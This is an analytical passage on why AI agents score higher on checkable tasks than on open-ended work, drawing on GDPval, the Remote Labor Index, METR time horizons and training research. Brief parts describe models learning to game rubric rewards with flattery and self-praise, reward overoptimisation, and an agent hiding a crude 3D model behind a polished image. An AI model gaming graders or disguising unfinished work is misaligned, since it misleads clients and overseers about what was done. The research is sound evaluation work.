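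A judge may also prefer work that resembles its own. OpenAI trained a grader based on GPT-5 to imitate GDPval's experts, and it agreed with them 65.7% of the time. It agreed with them less often on work by OpenAI's own strong models, which Patwardhan and colleagues connect with earlier evidence that models favour their own answers. Experts agreed with each other about five points more often than the grader agreed with them. Chance would produce 50% agreement, and the grader's margin above that was at most three quarters of the experts' margin. The grader also couldn't reliably grade 12 of the 220 tasks, in some cases because it had no internet access or could run only one programming language. The team doesn't regard it as a full replacement for the experts.

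Agreement among language models doesn't show that they agree with experts. In *Joules-to-GDP*, three small models from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI reached the same verdict in 72% to 77% of cases. That is slightly higher than the rate of agreement among GDPval's experts, though the two studies may measure agreement differently. Three models that shared a bias toward long, tidy documents would also agree very often, even if experts disagreed with them.

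The most informative test comes from the Center for AI Safety, which built an automated judge for the Remote Labor Index. The judge opens the AI's version of a project and a human's, and decides whether a client would accept the AI's. The team adjusted the judge's threshold until it passed about 3% of the work of four earlier models, to match the 3.3% that human evaluators had passed, and then applied it to two newer models. It passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, where the evaluators had passed 6.25%, and 18.8% of Opus 4.8's, where they had passed 8.33%. Even if the judge passed every GPT-5.5 project that the evaluators passed, they had rejected about two thirds of the GPT-5.5 projects it passed.

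The threshold worked on the old models because their failures were obvious. Newer models produce failed work that looks finished, and someone has to open the files in the right software and check them to find the problems. Language models are still weak at that, so the judge shares the agents' main weakness. The critic in the new set-up may have made this worse. If an agent revises its work until one language model accepts it, another will probably accept it too, whether or not a client would.

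Even so, the automated judge ranked the models almost as humans did, with a rank correlation of 0.90. I think an automated judge can help show which of two systems is better, but humans need to determine the success rate itself, and do so again for each new generation of systems. A company that reports a success rate from an automated judge, without a fresh sample of human verdicts, has not shown that clients would accept the work.

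### Low scores from capable systems

When GPT-5 lost a comparison on GDPval, its work was usually still usable. OpenAI asked other experts to rate a sample of these losses. They called about 29% bad or catastrophic, thought the model's version was better than the professional's in 23%, and found most of the rest acceptable but weaker. GPT-5 scored 39% and lost about 61% of its comparisons, so only about 18% of all its work was unfit for use.

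Accepting or rejecting work as a whole is an even harsher standard when the job has many requirements. According to figures that a reader copied from the *System Card* for Anthropic's June 2026 models, Claude Mythos 5 met 92.0% of the criteria on a set of legal tasks but met every criterion on only 16.9% of the tasks. The two figures are compatible, since a model with an independent 92% chance of meeting each of 21 criteria would meet them all about 17% of the time. Which figure matters more to a law firm depends on whether a lawyer will check the draft.

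Missing context lowers scores too. GDPval tested prompts cut to 42% of their original length by leaving out details such as where to find a figure in the files or how to format the result. GPT-5 did worse on these, mostly because it failed to work out what the task required. A new employee given the same short prompt would ask somebody, but agents in the first round of the Remote Labor Index couldn't because their instructions prohibited questions.

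Some standards are so obvious to professionals that nobody writes them down. GPT-5 put black squares in more than half of the PDF files it made, apparently without detecting them. When researchers told it to convert its documents to images and inspect them, the squares disappeared, and the share of slide decks with glaring formatting errors fell from 86% to 64%. The model could already inspect its work this way but had done so only 15% of the time. With the new instructions it did so 97% of the time, and its win rate rose by five points. The earlier score was therefore not the limit of its ability, although a user who didn't know to give those instructions would still have received the black squares.

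The choice of projects can also lower a score. Mazeika and colleagues left out freelance writing, partly because AI systems could already do many of those jobs. This exclusion probably makes the automation rate lower than it would be for a fair sample of all freelance work. But the index also leaves out teamwork and jobs that require talking to the client, which may well be harder for agents, so the overall direction of the bias is uncertain.

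### High scores for faulty work

Opus 4.1 beat GPT-5 on GDPval, but GPT-5 was more accurate. Experts praised Opus for layout and the look of its slides, and GPT-5 for following instructions and calculating correctly. Presentation is part of professional work, so a client may be right to prefer the better-looking report. But better formatting can raise a model's win rate without making the model better at accounting.

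Good presentation can also hide missing work. One project in the Remote Labor Index asked for a floor plan and realistic pictures of a redesigned bathroom. GPT-5.5 used an image generator to make an attractive picture, and delivered it with a crude, misshapen 3D model that the picture didn't show. Anyone who looked only at the picture would have passed the work.

Judges need time to catch such things. Evaluators for the Remote Labor Index took 11.4 minutes on average to judge projects that had taken professionals more than a day. That was enough in 2025, when a typical failure was a video eight seconds long instead of eight minutes, and evaluators could stop at the first fatal flaw. Passing a project properly takes much longer, because the evaluator has to check all of it. Mazeika and colleagues expected evaluators to agree less as the work improved, and suggested using more experienced evaluators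 and giving them more time. With 41% of projects passing instead of 2.5%, far more need that kind of attention.

Judges wouldn't find every fault even if they had more time. Suppose a model builds a budget spreadsheet and enters the total as a number instead of a formula. The total is correct when the spreadsheet is judged but wrong as soon as somebody changes a price. The Remote Labor Index and GDPval both measure whether work looks right to a competent person at the time of judging. The Remote Labor Index excludes work that only time can test, such as improving a website's position in search results, and GDPval's experts judge a document before anyone has used it.

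An average such as the win rate can also hide rare but serious errors, because it counts each one as a single loss, the same as a loss caused by a poorly designed chart. About 3% of the GPT-5 losses that experts re-examined were catastrophic, a category that includes wrong diagnoses and advice to commit fraud. That is a little under 2% of all its work.

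## Possible causes of the gap

Strict judges and missing context lower scores on open-ended work, but the audits of the Remote Labor Index found too few wrongful rejections to explain why nearly every project failed in 2025. Five explanations for the gap come up most often. Several can be true at once, and they are easiest to tell apart by their predictions:

| Explanation | Prediction |
|---|---|
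| Training: developers reward models mainly through automatic checks | Models improve first where developers have checks, and a good reward for open-ended work would narrow the gap |
| Feedback: agents can test and repair checkable work while doing it | An agent does much worse at the same task if it can't run any tests |
| New ideas: open-ended tasks need more of them | Models also struggle with checkable tasks that need a new idea, but do well at routine open-ended ones |
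| Familiarity: checkable tasks resemble the training data | Scores drop on unusual checkable tasks, such as programs in a rare language |
| Grading: judges are stricter than tests | The gap shrinks when the same standard applies to both kinds of work |

Stricter grading clearly contributes to the gap, since maintainers in METR's study would not have merged roughly half of the code that passed the tests. But it can't explain why agents do far better at some software tasks than at others when both are graded by tests.

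### Training on automatic checks

Reinforcement learning is training by trial and reward. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, the reward comes from an automatic check, so nobody has to write model answers or judge the attempts. The usual procedure is:

1. The developer collects problems and a check for each, such as an answer key or a test suite.
2. The model attempts the same problem several times.
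3. The check gives each attempt a reward, usually 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure.
4. The training program compares each reward with the average for that problem.
5. It adjusts the model so that attempts like the better ones become more likely and attempts like the worse ones less likely.
6. It repeats this over many thousands of problems.

The Chinese company DeepSeek, which made the method widely known in January 2025, does the comparison in step 4 with

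$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar{r}}{s}$$

where $r_i$ is the reward for attempt $i$, and $\bar{r}$ and $s$ are the mean and standard deviation of the rewards for that problem. If two of eight attempts pass, each pass gets +1.73 and each failure −0.58. If all eight pass or all eight fail, the model learns nothing from the problem. With this method, DeepSeek raised one model's score on a mathematics competition from 15.6% to 71.0%.

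Wei's "verifier's law" holds that the easier a task is to verify, the easier it is to train an AI to solve it, and that AI will solve every task that is both solvable and easy to verify. He reasons that anyone who can check solutions can turn the check into a reward, and that quick, accurate checks let a model learn from far more attempts. As evidence, he points out that most AI benchmarks are easy to verify and that models have solved most of them. But he also thinks a hard-to-verify benchmark would struggle to become popular. That leaves few such benchmarks for comparison, so we can't tell from this record how much of the progress is due to verifiability.

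Even with a good check, a model learns little if it rarely passes. A model that solves a problem once in a thousand tries will pass at least once in fewer than 1% of groups of eight attempts, and it learns nothing from the other groups. Scores that reward partial progress help. Wei's example is AlphaEvolve, a Google system that searches for better solutions to problems such as fitting 11 hexagons into the smallest possible larger hexagon. Any reduction in the larger hexagon's size counts as an improvement.

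If reinforcement learning caused the recent gains, progress should slow when developers can no longer expand it so quickly. *METR time horizons now 10x/year* forecasts slower growth in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning takes up a sizable share of developers' computing. It estimates that METR's time horizons were growing about tenfold a year, compared with threefold before 2024. There was no sign of a slowdown by November 2026, when Kinniment and colleagues reported a doubling time of about 3.6 months, which is still about tenfold a year.

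### Transfer to other tasks

Training on checkable tasks can cause the gap only if its benefits stay mostly within those tasks. In 2025, Maggie Huan and colleagues tested how far the benefits spread by training two copies of a 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on mathematics. They rewarded one copy for correct answers and trained the other to imitate worked solutions. The rewarded copy also did well in other areas, while the imitating copy often got worse in them. But most of the tests outside mathematics also had answer keys, so the experiment is better evidence of transfer between subjects than of transfer to open-ended work.

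Chuxuan Hu and colleagues found less transfer the same year. They compared open models before and after reinforcement learning and trained models on one domain at a time. The gains were large on tasks similar to the training problems but inconsistent on other tasks, where they sometimes disappeared.

Adithya Bhaskar, Xi Ye and Danqi Chen (2025) report that training on verifiable rewards helps only a little with open-ended requests such as essay outlines and meal plans. They trained small models to reason before answering ordinary chat requests and used a second model to score the answers. This raised scores on three chat benchmarks by three to seven points over the standard method. Language models also graded those benchmarks, so some of the gain may reflect a style that such models score highly.

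Even a gain on the trained task can be misleading. Rulin Shao and colleagues (2025) trained a Qwen mathematics model with random rewards, and its score on a mathematics test still rose by 21 points, compared with 29 points for correct rewards. Other model families didn't improve in this way. The training probably brought out habits the Qwen model already had, and the same could happen in a transfer experiment.

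All of these models are small by late-2026 standards, and the leading developers publish little about their training. The experiments support a moderate version of the training explanation, in which training also helps on related problems, but helps less as tasks become less similar.

### Rewards for open-ended work

Developers can also try to reward open-ended work directly. With a rubric reward, a language model marks each answer against a rubric, and the weighted total becomes the reward. Anisha Gunjal and colleagues at Scale AI used this method in 2025 to train a small model on medical and scientific questions. On HealthBench, a test of health conversations, the model scored up to about 30% higher, in relative terms, than one trained on a judge's single overall rating of each answer. HealthBench also grades with rubrics, which may have favoured the method.

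Zenan Huang and colleagues (2025) built more than 10,000 rubrics and used them to train a model on about 5,000 examples, which raised its scores on open-ended benchmarks by about five points. The model also learned to game the rubrics, so the team had to add one that penalised flattery and self-praise.

Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton studied this kind of failure in 2022. They let one large reward model stand in for human judgment, trained other reward models to imitate it, and then trained language models to score well with the imitations. The imitations' scores kept rising, but the score from the stand-in rose at first and then fell. For reinforcement learning, the stand-in's score roughly followed

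$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

where $d$ measures how far training has moved the language model from its starting point, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ depend on the reward model. The score peaks at $\log d = \alpha/\beta - 1$, and training beyond that point makes the work worse. More accurate reward models move the peak further out. A proof checker has almost no false passes, so developers can train against it for much longer than against a rubric.

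Moonshot AI, another Chinese company, tried to improve the judge. Its Kimi K2 model (2025) uses rubrics to rank its own answers to open-ended requests, and the company keeps training this judging ability on tasks with automatic checks. The method therefore relies on judgment carrying over from checkable tasks to open-ended ones.

### Testing and repairing during the work

An automatic check can help an agent even if no developer has trained a model on the task. Brooker compares agents to electronic circuits, in which engineers get accurate results from poor components by feeding the output back into the input. Developers used to run a model's code, read the error message and ask for a correction, but an agent can now do this itself. He expects the quality of this feedback to eventually limit what coding agents can do, which would make database storage software easier for them than websites.

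In *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, an April 2026 post from the AI safety non-profit Redwood Research, Ryan Greenblatt argues in detail that feedback is important. He focuses on software engineering (SWE) tasks that an agent can easily check by itself and that need few ideas beyond those already on the internet. He guessed that by March, public models in a good set-up had a time horizon of somewhere between a month and several years on such tasks, meaning that they could complete half of the tasks that would take a person that long. This assumed a computing budget similar to the cost of hiring a person. His guess implied a time horizon about 20 times as long as on METR's tasks, whereas he had once expected it to be four times as long.

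In his account, the agent first writes a set of tests and then works against it for a long time. It still makes poor decisions, but the tests reveal many of them before they do lasting damage. A simple model shows how much this can matter. Suppose an agent has a probability $\varepsilon$ of making a fatal mistake in each hour's worth of human work, and catches and repairs a share $c$ of those mistakes. The length of task that it finishes half the time is

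$$h = \frac{\ln 0.5}{\ln\big(1 - \varepsilon(1-c)\big)}$$

If $\varepsilon$ is 5% and the agent catches nothing, $h$ is about 13.5 hours. Catching 95% of the mistakes raises it to 277 hours, about 20 times as long, and catching 99% raises it to nearly 1,400 hours. Small improvements in catching mistakes can add months to the horizon, which is one reason Greenblatt expects each doubling on these tasks to come more easily than the last.

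A constant error rate doesn't fit all of Greenblatt's expectations. It implies that the horizon at 90% success should be about 15% of the horizon at 50%, but he puts the 90% horizon at hours or days and expects the 50% horizon to reach years. A commenter on the LessWrong version of *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* suggests that some tasks have a part that needs a new idea or good taste, and that agents get stuck there however well they handle the rest. Greenblatt largely agrees. Good feedback may therefore explain why agents can finish some huge tasks, and the need for new ideas may explain why they fail at others of the same length.

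Greenblatt's own trials suggest the same. He spent an hour or two writing guidance, then set agents to work on two software projects that he thought would each take people 3 to 30 years of labour. They completed what looked like 3 to 12 months of useful work, though the code was of low quality. On an AI research task that was equally easy to check, they made only about a week's progress. They were poor at finding ideas and at deciding which ones to pursue. However, the task was to improve something already well optimised, so easy gains were scarce. Greenblatt also hasn't said what any of these tasks were, so nobody can repeat the trials.

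METR (2026) noticed a related weakness in Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5. The model solved some software tasks that no public model had solved in METR's earlier tests, but it chose poor measures of success on a more open-ended research task. Agents can still succeed at some new problems. The model that found the faster 3SUM algorithm combined known techniques in a way that specialists had missed, and it could check its reasoning on that problem step by step.

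To compare the effects of training and feedback, Greenblatt considers tasks that developers can check but agents can't, for example because the tests are hidden. Developers can still train models on these tasks. He thinks agents do much worse on them than on tasks they can check themselves, and only somewhat better than on tasks that are hard for anyone to check. If so, feedback during the work matters more than rewards in training. This is his impression from using the models, and nobody seems to have measured it.

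### Splitting the work into small parts

Another commenter on *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* thinks these tasks are mostly easy to divide. Someone who joins a project to copy an existing program can pick one failing test, see what the original does, fix the copy and run the tests again. A large team could finish the job this way even if each person stayed for only a few days. The commenter would therefore measure how long each person must stay for such a team to succeed, and guesses a few days or a week for these tasks.

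This view predicts that AI will do well on large tasks that divide easily and much worse on tasks where someone has to keep the whole design in mind. Greenblatt accepts much of it, but says that an agent that can do what each team member does in a week could still speed up AI research a lot.

The two sides also disagree about how much human work the largest projects represent. Claude models wrote a C compiler, a program that turns C code into instructions for a computer, almost without help. Greenblatt estimates that it represents roughly a year of one person's work, while a critic would say more than a month. The critic adds that it is over 100,000 times slower than an ordinary compiler. Greenblatt replies that the project never aimed to produce fast code. The models did well at what the project asked for and tested, but poorly on speed, which it left out.

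### MirrorCode

The best public evidence on very large checkable tasks comes from Epoch AI's *MirrorCode*, a benchmark that METR funded and helped to develop. An agent has to rebuild an existing program without seeing its source code. It may run the original with any input, read the documentation and look at example tests, but it has no internet access. The 25 programs range from simple command-line tools to programming-language interpreters.

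The agent's copy must match the original's output exactly on every test, visible or hidden. The agent can run the visible tests any number of times, but Epoch AI keeps an average of 34% of the tests hidden, so the agent can't pass by storing a table of the expected outputs.

*MirrorCode* (Rein, 2026) presented its first results as evidence that AI can already do some coding tasks that take people weeks. Claude Opus 4.7 later rebuilt gotree, a biology toolkit with about 16,000 lines of code, in 14 hours for $251. Epoch AI estimates that a person without AI would need between 2 and 17 weeks. The best versions of gotree passed 2,000 of 2,001 tests, which counts as a failure under the benchmark's rule. According to The Decoder's *An AI model programmed nonstop for 19 days*, Opus 4.7 led with 56% in mid-2026, but every model still failed on the most complex programs.

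These results fit several explanations equally well. Agents get excellent feedback, can use the original program to answer nearly every question about what the copy should do, and can divide the work easily. METR has suggested that agents do better here than on its other tasks because the specification is precise and checkable, because companies already train on similar tasks, or both. Researchers now study such training directly, and *ProgramGym (2026)* is about building practice environments for agents that reproduce whole programs.

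Memorisation could also help, since the original programs are open-source and models were probably trained on their code. Epoch AI screened for this and found that models rebuilt several programs they showed no sign of having memorised and failed on others they had partly memorised. Memorisation therefore can't be the main cause of the scores, but the screen doesn't rule out help from familiarity with similar programs.

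In *Import AI 466*, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark (2026) concludes more broadly that agents can learn how an unfamiliar system behaves by trying it out. That would be useful well beyond software, but most systems don't come with an exact copy of the right answer; for example, a client who wants a better logo can't give the agent a finished one to compare with.

### The forecast for the end of 2026

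Greenblatt forecast that by the end of 2026, the 50% horizon on large, easy-to-check tasks that need few new ideas would be years to decades. No published test has tasks long enough to confirm this. The 27-hour horizon that METR reported in November covers a broader range of checkable tasks. Multiplying it by his factor of 20 gives 540 hours, or about three months of full-time work. Reaching a year of full-time work, about 2,000 hours, would take a factor of 74. He had considered a factor well above 100 plausible, so the November figure is consistent with his forecast.

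He also applied his factor to a very uncertain estimate. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) reports that METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon in early 2026 at about 12 hours, with a 95% range from 5.3 to 66 hours. Multiplying that range by twenty gives anywhere from under three weeks to nearly eight months of full-time work.

In mid-2026, models failed on the MirrorCode programs that Epoch AI thinks would take a person months, which suggests that their horizons on such tasks were weeks or months long. Newer models may do better, and so might the same models with a more elaborate set-up than Epoch AI's simple one. Checking the forecast would require a test with many tasks that would take a person years, which would be very expensive to build and run.

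### A test of the explanations on METR's tasks

In 2026 a researcher used METR's task data to look for the properties that make some tasks easier for AI than their length suggests. The study covered two of OpenAI's models, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.3-Codex, and two of Anthropic's, Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6. For each model and task, the researcher took the difference between the actual success rate and the rate that the model's time-horizon curve predicts:

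$$\text{residual} = \text{actual success rate} - \text{rate predicted from the task's length}$$

If the curve predicts a 67% success rate on a two-hour task and the model passes five of six runs, the residual is about +16 points. The researcher averaged the residuals over the four models. GPT-5.4 then explored each task with the same tools an agent would have and rated it on about 25 factors. These included whether the agent could easily check its score, whether the task resembled the training data, whether known ideas were enough, and whether several people could take turns at the work.

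The three factors the researcher had named in advance as the most promising had small effects, and one effect was the opposite of what the researcher expected. Among the other factors, only one was statistically significant. Models did slightly better on tasks that known approaches could solve, but this result barely passed the significance threshold, and only on one of three measures.

The researcher still believes that the gap is real, partly because it may be much larger outside METR's suite, which has only automatically graded tasks from a few technical fields. The ratings could also be poor, because GPT-5.4 saw no reference solutions and mostly gave yes-or-no answers. The researcher's best guess, based on reading many records of agents at work, is that agents do well on familiar tasks and on tasks where they can improve a solution step by step. Both patterns would be connected with difficulty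 finding new approaches.

A set of automatically graded tasks can't test the training and grading explanations, because it has no open-ended tasks for comparison. Any advantage that all the tasks share lengthens the model's time horizon and doesn't appear in the residuals. Factors that do vary within the set may vary too little for their effects to be detectable. For example, if a factor has a correlation of 0.6 with success across all kinds of work but varies only a quarter as much within the set, its correlation there would be about 0.18. With 150 tasks and a correction for testing 25 factors, the correlation would have to be around 0.25 to count as significant.

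Effects are harder to find because the four models are strong. Opus 4.6, with a horizon of about 12 hours, should pass around 98% of 15-minute tasks if its curve has a slope of 1, so a helpful factor could barely raise its success rate on short tasks. The predicted rates also contain errors, because the standard curve misses the flat stretch that Nguyen and Fithian found between 2 and 30 minutes.

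Some tasks in the suite let agents check their scores and others don't, but this made no clear difference to performance. This counts against the simple claim that feedback makes agents better at software work. Feedback may matter mainly on much longer tasks, where an agent has time to make and fix many mistakes, or only when a task also needs few new ideas.

### Tasks that only look unverifiable

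One researcher, who had 12 models reproduce a 2018 experiment, argues that a task can seem impossible to verify because current models are bad at it. GPT-4 Turbo filled the hardest parts of the program with placeholders. GPT-4.1 and o3 wrote nearly correct programs with subtle errors that a check could catch, such as a missing minus sign that made the two opponents cooperate. All three GPT-5.6 attempts largely succeeded. Training on this task would have looked hopeless in 2023, but a list of 14 requirements for the task could later have provided a useful reward.

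The argument works for tasks where the goal is clear but models are too weak to get close to it. It also explains how people can try each new model, reject its research ideas, and not notice that the ideas are improving. But the 2018 experiment had a published description, and a knowledgeable person could have written the requirements before any model attempted it. Better attempts also don't create an agreed standard for work such as short stories, where people want different things, or shorten the wait for evidence on whether a five-year strategy worked.

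### Which parts of the gap should close

A gap caused by unfamiliar tasks is the easiest to close. Developers can collect examples of almost any kind of work that clients pay for, so this gap should close one kind of work at a time, with rare or private work last. A gap caused by training should also close if rubric rewards become harder to game, or if the benefits of training with automatic checks spread further than they did in the 2025 experiments. Otherwise it could widen, because developers can keep improving models on checkable tasks.

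A shortage of new ideas may last longer, but nothing suggests it is permanent. Greenblatt thinks taste and judgment come mostly from pretraining (the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict huge amounts of text), except in areas where developers apply a lot of reinforcement learning. He estimates that pretraining advances two to three times more slowly than AI overall. If he is right, judgment will keep improving but fall further behind in the near term.

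Better models won't automatically remove a gap caused by missing feedback. Engineers can build simulators and tests for some open-ended work, and agents may learn to inspect their own results more carefully, as GPT-5 did when researchers told it to look at its documents. But an agent can't test what a company's reputation will be in ten years. People can't either, so they rely on experience and judgment, and a model with good enough judgment could match them without being able to check its work.

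Differences in grading don't depend on the models, so testers can remove them immediately by applying one standard to both kinds of work. This lowers scores on checkable tasks without changing the models' abilities.

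## Whether progress on checkable tasks carries over to tasks that need judgment

Anyone who uses a model's score on checkable tasks to judge its ability on open-ended ones assumes that both its level of performance and its rate of improvement carry over. But a model may do worse on open-ended tasks than on checkable ones of the same length, improve at them more slowly, or both.

### Level and rate

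Imagine that testers could measure a time horizon for tasks that need judgment as well as for checkable ones, and that both grew exponentially:

$$C(t) = C_0\,2^{t/a} \qquad\qquad J(t) = J_0\,2^{t/b}$$

Here $C$ is the horizon on checkable tasks, $J$ is the horizon on tasks that need judgment, $t$ is the time in months, and $a$ and $b$ are the doubling times. $J_0$ and $C_0$ determine whether the level is lower, and $a$ and $b$ determine whether growth is slower. The lag depends on both level and growth, and is the number of months since the checkable horizon was as long as the judgment horizon is now.

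In the following invented example, the checkable horizon is 16 hours and doubles every four months, so it reaches 128 hours in a year. The judgment horizon could behave in several ways:

| Judgment horizon | Doubling time | Now | In a year | Lag now | Lag in a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lower, same rate | 4 months | 2 hours | 16 hours | 12 months | 12 months |
| Lower, slower | 12 months | 2 hours | 4 hours | 12 months | 20 months |
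| Lower, faster | 3 months | 2 hours | 32 hours | 12 months | 8 months |
| Equal, slower | 12 months | 16 hours | 32 hours | None | 8 months |

Testers who measured only once, a year from now, might find a judgment horizon of 32 hours. They couldn't tell whether the gap was closing or had just opened, because either could produce that figure. Plotting the horizons in hours can also make judgment seem to fall further behind when its lag is constant. If both horizons double every four months, judgment stays 12 months behind, but the difference grows from 14 hours to 112 in a year.

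Nobody has measured $J$. Testers report results on open-ended work as win rates, ratings or acceptance rates, and it isn't obvious whether a rise in acceptance from 20% to 30% is faster or slower progress than a rise in time horizon from one hour to four. METR avoided this difficulty in its first study of the problem by comparing cleaner and messier tasks on the same scale.

### Messier and cleaner tasks

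Kwa and colleagues (2025) listed 16 "messiness" factors, which are ways they expected real work to differ from test tasks and to be harder for agents. Examples include a novel situation, a limited resource and the need to coordinate with others in real time. They scored each task that took people at least a minute by counting how many of the factors it had.

Most of METR's tasks scored low for messiness, with a mean of 3.2 and none above 8. The team thought that writing a good research paper would score between 9 and 15. Agents succeeded less often on messy tasks than the tasks' length predicted, by about eight percentage points for each point of messiness. At that rate, an agent that passes 60% of tasks with a score of 2 should pass about 28% of equally long tasks with a score of 6.

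The team also split the tasks into a messier and a cleaner half and compared successive models on each. Success rates were lower on the messier half but rose about as fast as on the cleaner half, with no sign of a plateau.

The result covers only checkable tasks, because the study scored every task automatically. Even the messier half were checkable tasks with some features of real work, and all the tasks were much less messy than a research paper. Extending the trend from a messiness score of 3.2 to 9 would lower success rates by about 46 percentage points, and extending it to 15 would lower them by about 94. Few agents had success rates high enough to fall that far, so the relation must change somewhere beyond the tested range.

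The newest model in the study was Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from February 2025. Developers had only recently begun to rely on reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which could speed up progress only on checkable tasks. If the rates of progress on checkable tasks and on tasks that need judgment diverged later, this study couldn't have detected it.

### Trends in other fields

METR also found different horizons but similar growth rates when it looked beyond its own tasks. Thomas Kwa and Vincent Cheng reported in July 2025 that horizons for operating a computer through its screen were 40 to 100 times shorter than those for coding, mathematics and science questions, but were growing at a similar rate. If horizons double every four months, computer use is 21 to 27 months behind. Self-driving cars were an exception, with horizons growing by only about 0.6 doublings a year.

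These comparisons show that AI can perform much better in one subject than in another and still improve at the same rate in both. But nearly all the benchmarks were scored automatically, so they are much stronger evidence on whether progress carries over between subjects than on whether it carries over from checkable to open-ended work.

Time horizons may not suit some kinds of work. Nguyen and Fithian point out that when METR tried the method on questions about videos, the time people needed for a task hardly predicted whether AI would succeed. They also cite a 2026 study by Matthias Mertens and colleagues, based on thousands of workers' evaluations of labour-market tasks, which found that human time was a poor predictor over a broad range of economically useful work. If a model does about as well on ten-hour tasks as on one-hour tasks, a tiny improvement can move its horizon from one hour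 to ten. A doubling time on such work would be a poor measure of how fast ability was growing.

Epoch AI's analysis of whether AI progress has sped up gives the best reason to suspect that rates of progress on the two kinds of task have diverged. It found an acceleration on three measures, all concentrated in programming and mathematics, but none on another benchmark, WeirdML V2. Models attempt WeirdML V2 tasks without external tools, a set-up that recent reinforcement learning has not focused on. Epoch AI warns that progress on tasks whose results are hard to verify may not have sped up in the same way.

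The training explanation of the gap predicts that pattern, but the pattern is weak evidence for it. WeirdML V2 has only about a year of data from before reasoning models, which developers train to work through a problem at length before answering, so an acceleration could easily go unnoticed. The benchmark is also scored automatically, so it shows that progress can differ between checkable tasks but doesn't measure judgment.

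### METR's update of November 2026

METR needed new tasks because models were passing almost everything in the old set. METR's *Progress Report* (2026), which covers December to February, explains that most of the original tasks took people eight hours or less, and that models passed nearly all of the tasks even after the set was enlarged to 228. When a model passes nearly every long task, there are few failures from which to estimate the task length at which its success rate drops to 50%.

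Kinniment and colleagues therefore added tasks that would take people far longer, along with more open-ended tasks relevant to automating AI research. They estimate that time horizons on METR's largely software-based tasks are doubling about every 3.6 months. On the new, harder tasks with checkable answers, the best public models have time horizons of up to 27 hours.

A rough calculation from two endpoints gives a slightly slower rate. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a horizon of 59 minutes in February 2025. Reaching 27 hours 21 months later took 4.8 doublings, or one every 4.4 months. This doesn't contradict the fitted trend, because the two horizons come from different sets of tasks and a trend fitted to many models needn't pass through either of them.

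The trend is less consistent when measured from a different model. Claude Opus 4.6 had an estimated horizon of about 12 hours in February 2026, and doubling every 3.6 months would have brought the record to nearly 70 hours by November. Either the February estimate was too high, which is well within its wide 95% range, or the new tasks are harder than earlier tasks of the same length. In January 2026, Cotra's median forecast for the longest horizon at the end of the year was about 24 hours, with an 80% chance that it would be less than about 40. She called her forecasts much too conservative in March, after the Opus 4.6 result, but the November figure is close to her original median.

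METR also compared models directly with skilled humans on its coding and optimisation tasks, and the models usually matched or beat them. This comparison doesn't require a fitted curve or an assigned length for each task, but the result depends on who was tested. Someone who had worked on the same program for years might have done better. The result also explains part of the difficulty named in the update's title, because once models do as well as the available people, human results no longer show how far ahead a stronger model is.

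The update tests carry-over most directly with tasks that are hard to score. Kinniment and colleagues report that models are improving on these too, but from a lower level. Newsroom America, summarising *MIT Technology Review*, describes two of them. In one, models had to score philosophical arguments, and they did worse than people. In the other, models designed new AI evaluations, which METR researchers rated.

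Newsroom America reports that METR's employees considered none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, yet ratings for newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 rose to "borderline above the bar", from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. Both can be true if the bar marks competent work and a useful evaluation has to do more, such as measure something METR doesn't already measure.

Testers who counted only useful designs would have recorded 0% in both years and might have concluded that models had stopped improving. The graded rating shows that they improved, but it has no units, so nobody can tell whether moving from "clearly below" to "borderline above" in one year is faster or slower progress than a tenfold increase in the time horizon.

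Finding no useful designs may also be weaker evidence than it seems. If METR's staff had rated 20 designs and rejected all of them, the true share of useful ones could still be as high as 14%, with 95% confidence. What the result shows about models also depends on how often the same raters would accept designs by capable people, since most first ideas for a new evaluation, whether from people or models, are probably not worth building.

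The philosophy task has a different weakness. Testers have to grade a model's scores against something, such as experts' scores. A model can then do poorly because it misses a flaw in an argument or because it gives less weight than the experts do to some quality such as originality, and only the missed flaw clearly shows poor reasoning. If the experts disagree a lot, testers can't use the task to distinguish well between a good judge and a very good one.

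Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist known for the view that AI is a "normal technology" that will change society gradually, welcomed the turn to more creative evaluations. He wasn't surprised that models fall short on open-ended tasks, and thinks a fuller understanding needs much more work. Matt Putz, one of the update's authors, expects that trends on hard-to-verify tasks will remain difficult to establish. There is good evidence for the shortfall Kapoor describes, though two ratings a year apart can show a direction but hardly a trend.

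### How firm the trend is

Several researchers have reanalysed and criticised the measurements on checkable tasks. An error in the estimated growth of the horizon on these tasks would change the apparent lag on tasks that need judgment, even if judgment were measured perfectly.

METR's method assumes that a task's difficulty for an AI rises linearly with the logarithm of the time the task takes humans. Nguyen and Fithian instead fit a curve, because difficulty barely rises between 2 and 30 minutes. The change matters most for models of the GPT-4 era. For six models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, the new curves gave substantially different horizons, some of them outside METR's 95% ranges. For the strongest models, the old and new curves are nearly the same.

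Nguyen and Fithian don't dispute the overall exponential growth in METR's chart. They also estimated an ability score for each model that doesn't need converting into hours. After rescaling, these scores match METR's horizons almost exactly ($R^2$ = 0.996, where 1 is a perfect match), so the steady rise in METR's chart is also a steady rise in measured ability on its tasks.

Errors in the level of the horizons are larger. METR's note on modelling assumptions estimates that allowing for noise in the human times might cut the horizons of leading models by about 30%, and possibly by as much as 60%. One reason is that overestimated times are especially common among the tasks that seem longest, and models that pass those tasks get credit for more human work than they did. An error that multiplied every human time by the same factor would shift the horizons by that factor but leave the doubling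 time unchanged.

These errors are modest when converted to months of progress. With a doubling time of 3.6 months, a horizon estimate that is 30% too high puts a model less than two months ahead of where it should be, and an estimate that is double the true value puts it 3.6 months ahead. An error that mainly affects newer models would also change the estimated growth rate, but perhaps not by much. When METR corrected a mistake in its fitting procedure in early 2026, its estimates of recent horizons fell by up to 20%, and earlier ones fell by less. If horizons doubled every four months for two years, cutting the last one by 20% would lengthen the doubling time to only about 4.2 months.

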